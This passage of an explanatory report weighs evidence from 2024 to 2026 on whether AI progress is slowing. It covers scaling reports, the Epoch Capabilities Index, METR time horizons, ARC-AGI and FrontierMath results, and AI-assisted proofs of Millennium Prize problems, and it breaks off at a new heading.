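In *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI and now chief scientist at Thinking Machines, said that a model can write far more code than a person without making a researcher 100 times as productive, because the work gets stuck wherever the model has poor judgement or can't check itself. Charlie O'Neill, who leads model training at Baseten, thought the outcome depended on how far the current recipe of transformers and reinforcement learning is from the best learner that could run on a chip.

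Automation would probably speed up some kinds of research more than others. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, told the team behind Dwarkesh Podcast's experiment that many past improvements in data are the kind an automated researcher could find by trial and error, training small models on different selections of text and keeping the best one. An automated search for a new architecture as important as the transformer would be much more expensive, because the best candidate might look ordinary until somebody trained it at a scale few companies can afford.

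## The rate of progress in released systems since 2024

Released models are a more direct test of whether progress is about to slow than small experiments or historical estimates, and in late 2024 they seemed to support the plateau argument.

### Orion and GPT-4.5

In November 2024, three news organisations reported within days of each other that leading AI companies were gaining less than expected from larger models. Platformer's *AI companies hit a scaling wall* collects the claims. The Information wrote that OpenAI's next flagship model, code-named Orion, improved on GPT-4 far less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3, and might not beat earlier models at programming. Bloomberg reported that an upcoming version of Google's Gemini had fallen short of internal expectations and that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Opus was behind schedule. Sutskever told Reuters that the results of scaling up pretraining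 had plateaued.

Almost all of this came from unnamed employees. OpenAI declined to comment, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, posted "There is no wall" on X. Sutskever spoke under his own name, but he had left OpenAI earlier that year. Sophie Lebrecht of the Allen Institute for AI also spoke on the record, in Tech Brew's *Top AI models may have hit a wall*. She saw "a sort of saturated performance" in pretraining but plenty of room for improvement in post-training.

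According to *Next-Gen Models Show Limited Gains*, anonymous staff also said that Orion had matched GPT-4 a quarter of the way through its training. This is less promising than it sounds if Orion used ten times GPT-4's computation, because it would already have used 2.5 times GPT-4's total by then.

OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 on 27 February 2025. Lockwood's *GPT 4.5* lists its price as $75 per million input tokens, 15 times the price of GPT-4o, which is consistent with a very large model. OpenAI has not confirmed what it had expected of the model. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, told Transformer in *Where have the really big AI models gone?* that he believes OpenAI found it worse at programming than a smaller Anthropic model and considered this a disaster. Anthropic never released Claude 3.5 Opus.

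The best confirmation that data had become a problem came from the GPT-4.5 team. Weights & Biases' *OpenAI opens up about Pre-training GPT-4.5* quotes the team as saying "we're no longer compute constrained on the best models we can produce". The team estimated that language models were about 100,000 times less data-efficient than people, and expected data efficiency to improve by "10% here 20% there". If demand for text grows 2.4-fold a year, developers would need about six 15% improvements a year to offset it. That is demanding but not absurd, since developers have made many small improvements in computing efficiency.

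GPT-5 followed in August 2025. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that OpenAI very likely trained it with less computation than GPT-4.5, the first such decrease in the series. This outside estimate covers only the final training run. OpenAI's total spending on computation for research was rising, from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025.

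Epoch AI attributes GPT-5's smaller training run to reasoning techniques, which had made post-training a better use of money. Developers had typically used about 100 times as much computation for pretraining as for post-training, and the roughly tenfold gain from the new techniques made up for a much smaller pretraining run. OpenAI could have applied them to a model as large as GPT-4.5, but that would have required more experiments, more post-training data and more time than competition allowed. On this account, the smaller run is not evidence that larger pretraining runs had stopped working.

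### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Most tests become too easy within a few years, so the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many of them into one scale. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) sets out the calculation for a related index of mathematics problems. The chance that a model answers a question correctly is

$$P = \frac{1}{1+e^{-a(\theta-b)}}$$

where *θ* is the model's ability, *b* is the question's difficulty and *a* is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. Software finds the values that best match the recorded scores. New, harder tests extend the scale upwards. The units are arbitrary, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet fixed at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

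| Model | Release | ECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 130.0 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 137.6 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150.0 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | 155.1 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 167 |

GPT-4.5 scored 11 points higher than GPT-4 but 5 points lower than o1, which had come out two months earlier. The reports about Orion were therefore right that a much larger model wasn't enough to take the lead, but they didn't reflect the field as a whole, where progress sped up. Epoch AI finds that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year before them. In an earlier analysis, Epoch AI divided the record at April 2024 and found a rise of 8 points a year before that date and 15 after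 it.

GPT-6 Astra is a good test of the newer trend, because Epoch AI fitted the line only to models released up to June 2026. The line predicted a score of 165.3 for early September, with a 90% interval from 162.0 to 170.8, and GPT-6 Astra scored 167. The trend had looked less secure in August, when the best score was about two points below the line. No model released in July or August had beaten Claude Fable 5, but two months without a new high score are weak evidence of a plateau.

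The early period may also have been unusually slow. GPT-4 held the top score for almost a year, and Claude 3 Opus then beat it by only 0.3 points. Anyone who extrapolated from that year would have predicted a plateau just before the fastest progress on record. The doubling of the rate partly reflects the comparison with that slow year.

### METR's time horizon

METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems, uses a unit that is easier to interpret. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and has models attempt the same tasks. It then fits a curve of the form

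$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{\beta}}$$

where *t* is the time a person needs and *β* is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The time horizon, *h*, is the length of task the model completes half the time.

*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives horizons of 4 minutes for GPT-4, 40 minutes for o1, 3 hours for GPT-5 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026. The horizon doubled about every six months between GPT-4 and o1, and about every three months between o1 and Opus 4.6.

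The last figure is very uncertain. METR's 95% interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours, which puts the doubling time between two and five months. The interval is wide because the model solved some of the hardest tasks in the collection, leaving few failures to show the upper limit of its ability. Claude Mythos Preview, a later Anthropic model, reached at least 16 hours. METR regards estimates above 16 hours as unreliable, so the chart can no longer show whether progress at the frontier is speeding up or slowing down.

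A success rate of 50% is also a low bar, as Marcus points out in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports that the model's horizon was 4 hours and 49 minutes at a 50% success rate but only 27 minutes at 80%. If the fitted curve held at higher success rates, the horizon at 95% would be about two minutes.

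The tasks are tidier than most work. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* quotes METR's own list of differences, which includes automatic scoring, no other people or agents to deal with, and few limits on resources. Witkin also objects that METR timed a small and unrepresentative group of people. These are strong reasons not to assume that a model with a 12-hour horizon can replace an employee for 12 hours. The flaws matter less for the trend, because they also affected the earlier scores.

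### Readings from November 2026

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 18 November 2026, along with a report on its own research. OpenAI's models had improved by 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on the company's internal version of the ECI, according to the Russian news article *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). Epoch AI's lower figure of 14 points a year covers a different period. From GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra, the public scores rose at 15.8 points a year, which is close to OpenAI's figure.

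METR spent eleven weeks at Anthropic and found a sharper acceleration. Anthropic's version of the index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The result ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the data, and fell to 1.4 when every developer's models were included.

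Epoch AI's public scores show a similar pattern. Anthropic's best model improved by about 13 points a year from Claude 3 Opus to Claude Sonnet 4.5, and by about 22 points a year from Sonnet 4.5 to Claude Fable 5, which is 1.7 times as fast. Extending the second period to late July lowers the ratio to 1.5, because Claude Opus 5 scored no higher than Fable 5. About 3 of the 16 points gained between Sonnet 4.5 and Fable 5 only brought Anthropic level with GPT-5, so Anthropic's rate overstates the acceleration at the frontier.

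METR also found no significant bottleneck in data, algorithms or computation that would prevent further progress in the next 12 months, as quoted in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Evidence on the data premise rarely comes from outsiders who have seen a frontier developer's internal figures. But METR was not confident in this finding and had changed its mind several times during the investigation. The public can't check the finding either, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative from METR's report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

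Together, these measures rule out a general slowdown in progress by late 2026, at least on the kinds of task they cover. They are evidence against the version of the data premise in which usable text had run out by the end of 2024, as Sutskever's talk of peak data implied, and progress would suffer as a result. Progress on the index was faster in the two years after that date than in the two years before it.

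The results since 2024 are much weaker evidence about a shortage that begins around 2028, the central date in Villalobos and colleagues' forecast. If that forecast is right, developers still had unused text throughout this period, so the record doesn't show how they will do without it. A rising index also can't rule out a qualitative ceiling, because an ability that none of its tests measures doesn't affect the score.

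### Pretraining, reinforcement learning and longer answers

No frontier developer publishes how much each kind of training contributed to its models' gains, but comparing pairs of related models on Epoch AI's list gives a rough estimate.

| Main difference | Earlier or standard model | Later or enhanced model | Gain in ECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger pretraining run | GPT-4 | GPT-4.5 | 11.4 |
| Reasoning training | GPT-4o (August 2024) | o1 | 13.6 |
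| Reasoning training | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-R1 | 6.6 |
| Reasoning training | Qwen3 235B Instruct (July 2025) | Qwen3 235B Thinking (July 2025) | 5.7 |
| More computation per answer | GPT-5 | GPT-5 Pro | 0.3 |
| More computation per answer | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 Pro | 3.0 |

Reasoning training raised scores by as much as five months to a year of progress at the current rate. This gain includes the effects of both reinforcement learning and test-time compute, since reasoning models also write much longer answers. The extra computation in OpenAI's Pro versions added at most three points, or less than three months of progress. These differences are rough, because each score is often uncertain by two points or more in either direction.

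GPT-4.5 is the clearest public example of a larger pretraining run. In *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting*, tmychow argues that the model did as well as earlier scaling trends predicted. The baseline is Meta's Llama 3 family, whose models came out within eight months of each other and so differed mainly in size. The 405-billion-parameter model scored 13.6 points higher on the ECI than the 8-billion-parameter one and used about 50 times the computation, which is 8 points for each tenfold increase. GPT-4.5 scored more than 8 points higher than GPT-4 with about ten times the computation.

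But OpenAI's methods had also improved for two years by then. If these improvements were worth a factor of three each year, the trend in the Llama models would imply a gain of nearly 16 points, rather than the actual 11. The interval for GPT-4's score alone is nine points wide, so the evidence is too imprecise to show whether GPT-4.5 was on that trend. It does show that larger pretraining runs still helped.

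But they had become a poor use of money. Less than two months after releasing GPT-4.5, OpenAI released GPT-4.1, a much cheaper model that scored within 0.1 points of GPT-4.5 without reasoning training.

It is unclear whether larger pretraining runs produced gains again in 2026. Epoch AI expected GPT-6 to use more training computation than GPT-4.5, because post-training computation had been growing about tenfold every four months and could not keep up that pace for much more than a year. OpenAI has not published the figure for GPT-6. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5 twelve days apart, and their scores differed by almost five points. Either a larger pretrained model or better reinforcement learning could explain the gap.

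OpenAI continued to find new ideas for pretraining. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports that OpenAI's pretraining researchers credited people with all the central ideas for GPT-6 Astra, but described developing some of those for GPT-6.2 Astra in conversation with Codex, the company's programming agent. METR is confident that faster growth in training computation did not cause Anthropic's acceleration, so the likely causes are better methods, better data and more productive research.

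Ord's forecast of one or two more jumps in reasoning before the cost became prohibitive is also consistent with results so far. The best score has risen by 14 points since he made it in November 2025, about as much as o1 gained over GPT-4o, so by that measure there has been one more jump.

### What the gains cost

Even if progress is steady, each advance could require more computation than the last. For training, the increase has been smaller than the plateau argument would predict. Epoch AI notes that most of the leading models in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its training computation. One of them, o3, scored 21 points higher than GPT-4. That gain was almost twice GPT-4.5's, and o3 used less than a third of GPT-4.5's training computation.

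In *The Price of Progress*, another paper from November 2025, Gundlach and colleagues found that the price of a fixed level of performance was falling quickly, while the cost of running frontier models on a benchmark was rising by a factor of 3 to 18 each year. The cost rose because frontier models were larger and generated more text before answering.

Part of the cost has therefore moved from training a model to using it. The rise is evidence of a slowdown in the sense that gains cost more, but it doesn't show that the old relationship between cost and performance no longer holds, because costs were already rising steeply when scale came mainly from pretraining. A benchmark run also costs very little next to a training run, so even an 18-fold increase wouldn't necessarily stop a developer from making a better model, though it could limit how many customers can afford to use it.

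At OpenAI's list prices, its median researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day in October 2026, up from $1,500 in September, and the heaviest tenth of users each used at least $23,000 worth. Measures of research activity also rose, but TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* cautions that higher activity alone doesn't establish faster scientific progress.

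METR has tried to measure what such spending achieves using an "expenditure horizon", the budget at which a person and an AI agent would produce the same improvement. Agents are the better value only below that budget. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric to calculate exactly when AI agents become* describes a test on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Human contributors' work cost about $2,500 for each 1% increase in speed. Six AI models each had a budget of up to $10,000. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 achieved nothing that held up when METR checked it, while the later GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 improved the speed by about 1% and 1.5%. The highest expenditure horizon was $3,300.

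Spending more money soon stopped improving any one model's results, but newer models made more progress before that happened. The test started from a program that contributors had already improved dozens of times, so further gains were hard to find.

### Which abilities improved

Many sceptics accept that models have improved quickly but think the gains are confined to fields where software can check the answer. An April 2026 analysis by Epoch AI gives them some support. Progress accelerated on three of its four measures when reasoning models arrived, and all three rely heavily on programming and mathematics. Epoch AI warns that progress may not have accelerated on work that is harder to check.

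The fourth measure, WeirdML, doesn't fit this explanation well. It tests whether a model can write working machine-learning code within five attempts and without outside tools. A program scores the results, so they are easy to check, yet a single straight line fits the whole record best. Epoch AI suggests that developers had not focused their reinforcement learning on such restricted conditions. The result also fits Marcus's view that many recent gains come from tools such as code interpreters rather than from the models themselves. However, the record includes only about a year of scores from before reasoning models, so the analysis could easily have missed an acceleration.

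Reading a clock is another checkable task that models do badly. Stanford HAI reports that the best model got 50.1% on ClockBench, compared with 90.1% for people. The gap shows that ability is uneven, but it is weak evidence of a ceiling because a developer could generate millions of clock faces with known answers for training. The result also predates GPT-6 Astra. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that models also struggle to learn from their own earlier attempts in EBR-bench, a test based on a complex board game.

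OpenAI's figures for its own research work don't show a clear split between checkable and uncheckable tasks either. From August to October 2026, agents succeeded at an estimated 69% of communication tasks and 58% of analytical ones, but only 43% of tasks in building research infrastructure. Code is much easier to check than communication, yet agents succeeded at only 25% of assignments to write code for running models, compared with 79% of those to monitor training runs. The coding assignments may have been longer or harder, so these figures can't show which abilities improved most. Agents also succeeded at only 29% of assignments to build the environments for training and testing models that more reinforcement learning requires.

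How fast agents are improving at this work depends on which success rate one looks at. In the longer series in OpenAI's second *Research acceleration* report (November 2026), success on tasks that would take a person two to four hours rose from 23% to 46% between March and October, and on tasks of four to eight hours from 13% to 35%. In September 2026, the writer Ramez Naam had read OpenAI's first figures as flat, although OpenAI's first *Research acceleration* report (2026) described agents as succeeding more often at increasingly complex tasks.

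Naam updated his reading but remained sceptical. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, he estimates that OpenAI's agents reach 80% success only on tasks of about 16 minutes, and Google's only on tasks of about 9 minutes. Others had used benchmark scores to extrapolate a horizon 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure. He also finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than those forecasts implied.

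Both readings can be right. When METR's type of curve is fitted to OpenAI's data for two ranges of task length, the 50% horizon rises from about 50 minutes in March to 2.2 hours in October, doubling every five months. On the same curves, the 80% horizon rises only from about 13 minutes to 16. The calculation is rough because each curve is fitted to only two points, and OpenAI cautions that its researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate. If the pattern is real, agents became much more likely to finish long tasks but hardly more reliable on short ones.

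## Tests on problems whose answers are not in the training data

Most gains since 2024 came on the kinds of tasks that developers could anticipate and train for. If current methods have a qualitative ceiling, it should appear on problems that a model can't solve by recombining text it has read, such as puzzles with unfamiliar rules or questions that nobody has answered.

### What makes such a test fair

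The problems must be new to the model, and their answers must not have leaked into its training data. Keeping the questions secret only partly ensures this, because testing a commercial model requires sending them to its developer's computers. ARC Prize, a foundation that runs a well-known series of puzzle tests, therefore keeps two hidden sets of tasks, a "semi-private" one for commercial models and a fully private one. According to its technical report, *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), only the fully private set is "theoretically free from leakage".

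The answer to an unsolved problem cannot be in the training data, but a problem thought to be open may already have a solution in a paper that few people noticed. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), an OpenAI vice president claimed in October 2025 that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The model had instead found existing solutions in the literature.

The judge should also be independent of the developer. In mathematics, software can do much of the judging. Lean is a programming language for proofs, and its checker rejects any step that doesn't follow from the earlier ones. A person still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the original problem and decide whether the result is important.

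### The ARC-AGI puzzles

François Chollet designed the first ARC test in 2019. He reasoned that skill at a task is poor evidence of intelligence, because a developer can produce that skill with enough training examples. A better measure is how efficiently a system learns something new. The tasks therefore rely only on ideas that almost everyone has, such as objects and counting.

In ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and then applies it to a new grid. ARC-AGI-2 has harder rules, but each of its tasks was solved by at least two untrained members of the public. ARC-AGI-3 uses turn-based games without instructions instead. The player has to work out what each action does and what the goal is, then plan how to reach it.

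| Test | Model | Date | Score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2 | o3 | May 2025 | 3.0 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 92.5 |
| ARC-AGI-3, standard harness | Best model at launch | March 2026 | 0.5 |
| ARC-AGI-3, standard harness | GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 62.7 |
| ARC-AGI-3, Provider Adapter harness | GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 99.9 |

The last two scores are from the same model on the same set of games, but with different harnesses, the software that shows the game to the model and carries out its moves. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that under the standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it saves. The Provider Adapter harness uses features OpenAI designed to preserve the model's hidden reasoning between requests and to condense long conversations. With these features, Astra scored at least 96.7% at every reasoning setting,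 including "none".

TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including its own, compared the 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's score of 7.8%, which came from the standard harness. The right comparison for measuring progress since March is between 0.5% and 62.7%. The 99.9% is more informative, however, about whether there is a ceiling. The adapter gives the model a better memory, not hints about the games, and human players also remember what they were thinking a minute ago, so one success under those conditions is enough to refute a claim that the task is impossible.

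ARC Prize had expected models to need many more moves than people even after they learned to win. With the adapter, Astra used fewer moves than the median successful human player on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize calls this a major milestone but does not claim that Astra has general intelligence, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the real world.

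### Does practice on similar puzzles matter?

Developers can generate thousands of puzzles in the style of a public test and train on them. Outsiders can't check how much of this OpenAI did before it released Astra. A model trained this way still has to work out the hidden games, but its success on them is weaker evidence that it can solve unfamiliar problems in general.

A model can do well on one test format and poorly on the next. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 92.5% on ARC-AGI-2 but only 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3, although untrained people can solve both. Part of the gap comes from the harness, the software that runs the model during the test. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) reported a threefold improvement from retaining the model's reasoning and condensing its conversations, but tripling 7.8% would still give a score below 24%.

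The first scores on a new format are therefore the best indication of how models handle surprises, because developers have had little chance to prepare. On ARC-AGI-3, the first scores were close to zero, but six months later one model had a nearly perfect score. This improvement is strong evidence against a ceiling on the abilities the test measures. It is also compatible with Ord's narrower point that reinforcement learning mainly improves the skills developers choose to train.

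### FrontierMath and the Erdős problems

Tier 4 is the hardest level of Epoch AI's original FrontierMath collection. Its problems are research-level, but their writers know the answers. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 98%, and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated in September 2026, meaning that it can no longer distinguish between the best models. Epoch AI's *Open Problems* discloses that OpenAI paid for the creation of Tiers 1 to 4, so the result meets the condition of independence less well than it could.

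A newer collection, FrontierMath Erdős, uses problems that nobody had solved. Thomas Bloom, the mathematician who maintains the main list of Erdős problems, chose 68 from the 652 still open in August 2026. He looked for difficult problems whose solutions would each deserve a paper in a high-level journal. A model has to prove or disprove each statement in Lean. It gets one attempt per problem, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours, and has no internet access.

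Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems and the other four models tested solved none. Astra disproved one conjecture with a counterexample at a cost of $218 and proved another for $247.

Epoch AI also made less systematic attempts with larger budgets, which brought Astra's total to five problems. Astra solved the first two reliably, succeeding in all six attempts on one and all four on the other. It was less reliable on the three additional problems, solving two of them in one of three attempts each and the third in two of four. The five solutions cost over $220,000 in computation, including all the failed attempts.

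The 3% score probably understates how many of the problems Astra could solve in ordinary mathematical writing, because translating a proof into Lean can be a huge project. An OpenAI model's disproof of another Erdős conjecture, about distances between points, took 18 pages in ordinary language. The later Lean version ran to 1.2 million lines, mainly because it had to include a proof of an advanced result that the written version could cite.

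The score was also soon out of date as a measure of what AI systems could do. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems (25%) by 29 October. Many of those solutions came from a single OpenAI release that month. OpenAI hasn't disclosed enough about its failed attempts or spending to calculate a comparable success rate. The Erdős test is therefore the better measure of what a model can do for a known price, although the release is better evidence of what is possible at all.

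### Claims to have solved famous problems

In 2000, the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for solving each of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. Mathematicians had solved only one before 2026. Between September and November of that year, AI systems contributed to claimed solutions of two more and part of a third.

The first concerned the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a proof that a smooth flow can break down in finite time. The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026) reports that up to 10,000 copies of an unreleased model worked on the problem at once for about 88 hours and produced about 130 billion tokens.

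The model may have had help from unpublished human research. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had spent nearly a year on closely related problems, using OpenAI's Codex as well as Claude. OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before it became public, but it concedes that anonymised records of the two mathematicians' sessions may have played a part in making its models better. OpenAI also started its attempt after rumours spread that two Millennium problems had been solved, and knowing that a problem is solvable is a useful hint.

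Mathematicians believe OpenAI's proof is correct, but NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) found that they had learned little from its 166 dense pages. In October, a team led by Anders Hansen of Cambridge showed that the Lean proof doesn't match the written one. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that Hansen still thinks the Lean code solves the problem. OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs.

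The largest release was OpenAI's collection of 722 manuscripts in October. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* counts these as 706 significant results. Many came with Lean proofs, but OpenAI warned that the others could contain errors. Later that month, OpenAI announced a proof of the first half of the Yang–Mills problem, which is to determine whether a theory physicists use every day is mathematically sound. The five outside physicists OpenAI chose to check the proof confirmed that the Lean code addresses the right problem, but they did not claim to understand the written proof fully.

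On 20 November, Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He chose the general approach, and an internal version of Claude then made advances beyond his command of the mathematics, so the result is a test of a mathematician and a model working together. The same day, he and Buckmaster announced a stronger Navier–Stokes result, in which the flow breaks down without any outside force.

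| Result | Announced by | Checks by early December 2026 | Still missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navier–Stokes, with an outside force | OpenAI, September | Lean proof, which mathematicians believe is correct | A written proof that matches the Lean code |
| 722 manuscripts | OpenAI, October | Lean proofs for many of them | Reliable checks of the rest |
| Yang–Mills, first half | OpenAI, October | Lean proof, which five physicists matched to the problem | Publication of the written proof |
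| Riemann hypothesis | Alpöge, November | Lean proof, which several independent groups checked | A complete account for human readers |
| Navier–Stokes, without an outside force | Buckmaster and Alpöge, November | No known check outside the team | A numerical certificate on which the proof depends |

The Riemann proof has had the most convincing independent check. Within a day, the organisations behind Lean and its mathematical library certified both the statement and the proof. Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, also ran all 17 million lines through Lean's checker and the main theorems through a second, separately written checker, and neither found an error.

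Understanding the proof will take longer. Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), a working guide written with the help of AI models, runs to 265 pages and still relies on thirteen statements it doesn't prove. The Clay Mathematics Institute had not decided by December whether to award its prize, according to IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

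### The argument that language models can't jump

These results show that current systems can solve some problems whose solutions they haven't seen. Tom Zahavy, a researcher at Google DeepMind, proposes a higher limit in *LLMs can't jump* (2026). He thinks language models can find patterns and derive consequences but can't invent the new premises that a scientific revolution requires.

Zahavy distinguishes three kinds of inference. Deduction applies a known rule to a case. If rain makes streets wet and it has rained, the street is wet. Induction infers the rule from many examples of rain and wet streets. Abduction starts from a surprising result and proposes a cause. Someone who finds a wet street may infer that it has rained, but if the sky is clear, they have to think of another explanation. Zahavy's "jump" is the most creative form of abduction, in which the explanation requires a new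 basic principle.

Zahavy's case study is Einstein's general theory of relativity. He argues that Einstein could not have found it by induction, because the data gave almost no reason to replace Newton's theory of gravity. The only known anomaly was a tiny shift in Mercury's orbit, which astronomers attributed to an undiscovered planet. A system trained to reduce its prediction errors would have had almost no errors to reduce. If it looked for the simplest theory, it might well have added the planet, because introducing curved space complicates a theory before simplifying it. Much of the evidence for Einstein's theory came only after he published it.

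Einstein could not have deduced his starting principles either, because deduction needs premises. Zahavy accepts that a modern model could plausibly derive the final equations if given Einstein's assumptions. It might even have caught the mistake that led Einstein and his collaborator Marcel Grossmann to abandon nearly correct equations in 1913 and lose two years. A model might also detect that Newton's physics conflicts with the theory of electromagnetism, but it would still have to find the principle that resolves the conflict.

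Einstein's principle came from a thought experiment about a person in a box accelerating through empty space. The person sees dropped objects fall to the floor, exactly as they would under gravity. Einstein concluded that gravity and acceleration are locally the same. Zahavy thinks that this required imagining a physical experience, and that language models can't do so because they have no senses to connect their words to the world. He recommends training AI systems in simulated worlds where they can intervene and see what happens.

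The history supports Zahavy's claim that data alone did not lead to general relativity, but his conclusion about language models is less secure. His point about prediction errors applies mainly to pretraining. A trained model could propose a new principle while reasoning about a conflict between two theories, without any training signal that pointed towards it. Einstein's use of physical imagination also doesn't show that every inventor needs it. *LLMs Don't Pay for the Jump* (Balani and Panda, 2026) cites two replies that point to other routes to general relativity and to forms of abduction that don't involve the senses. The paper proposes a different missing ingredient, a physical mechanism that gives errors consequences serious enough to force a system to revise its beliefs. Its example is Max Planck's 1900 solution to a problem about the radiation of hot objects. Two historical cases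 with two different explanations are weak evidence for a permanent limit.

### Which results bear on Zahavy's argument

Zahavy describes solving an ARC-AGI grid puzzle as an abductive leap, because the puzzle gives too few examples for induction and no instructions for deduction. If he is right, a score of 92.5% on ARC-AGI-2 contradicts his broad claim that language models lack a mechanism for abduction. It doesn't contradict the narrower claim, about principles that nobody has thought of.

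Zahavy complained that ARC leaves out the manipulation of an imagined world. ARC-AGI-3, which appeared two months after his paper, partly addresses this because players have to experiment to learn the rules. In a separate set-up with programming tools, Astra wrote small models of the games and checked their predictions against what happened. But the designers built the games from familiar ideas, whereas Einstein had to question what physicists meant by gravity.

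*When the Canonical Completion Is Wrong* (2026) tested whether models can abandon their usual answer when the stated constraints exclude it, and several could. This experiment has a similar limitation, because the experimenters supplied the constraints, while a scientist making a jump has to work out which constraints matter.

The mathematical results are less relevant to the argument than their fame suggests. In Zahavy's scheme, proving someone else's conjecture is largely deduction, which he had already conceded models were getting good at. But finding a proof can also require new concepts. *Assessing LLMs' mathematical abilities requires understanding the various mechanisms of mathematical creativity* (2026) argues that none of deduction, induction or abduction alone can explain where new mathematics comes from, and Zahavy agrees that mathematics requires its own jumps.

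The Riemann hypothesis looked like a good test of this. Terence Tao, a mathematician at UCLA, said in March that mathematicians prized such problems partly because they were fairly sure a solution would need a new type of mathematics or a new connection between distant areas. Early reviewers say Alpöge's proof draws on many known results and adapts methods from a related set of theorems, the Weil conjectures, to ordinary whole numbers. That seems closer to a new connection than a new type of mathematics, but nobody yet understands the proof well enough to be sure. The Yang–Mills proof builds more clearly on existing work. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that the proof extends techniques Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s.

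Someone who believes that finite training data limits AI progress can therefore still argue that the models only recombined known ideas. But if recombination is enough to prove the Riemann hypothesis, models limited to it could still make a great deal of progress.

Scientific discovery is closer to what Zahavy had in mind, because a researcher has to propose a cause and test it against the world. *The Socratic PAUSE* (2026) notes that his proposed limit is still disputed, since laboratory experiments have confirmed selected predictions from hypotheses generated by the AI system Co-Scientist. These results show that the hypotheses were useful, but not that they needed a new principle, and selected successes don't show how often the system was wrong.

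Anthropic announced in September 2026 that Claude had helped discover a novel enzyme system, but this case is harder to interpret. The New York Times reported that a group in Copenhagen says it had studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude. If Claude received those findings before it made its proposal, the case fails the condition that the answer must not have leaked. Claude might still have added something of its own, but outsiders would need a record of what it received and when to check this, and without one the discovery is weak evidence on either side.

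A more direct test of Zahavy's argument would be to train a model only on text written before 1907 and ask it to reconcile gravity with Einstein's earlier work. If the model proposed that gravity and acceleration are equivalent, the claim that language models can't jump would be very hard to defend. Failure would be less informative, because the surviving text from that period is tiny compared with a modern training dataset, and almost every physicist at the time missed the idea too.

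## Comparisons with human learners and with rival methods

Children learn language from far less text than current models do, so a more data-efficient way of learning it must exist. Supporters of the methods premise take this as a sign that current training lacks something fundamental. Several rival research programmes aim to supply it.

### How much language a child hears

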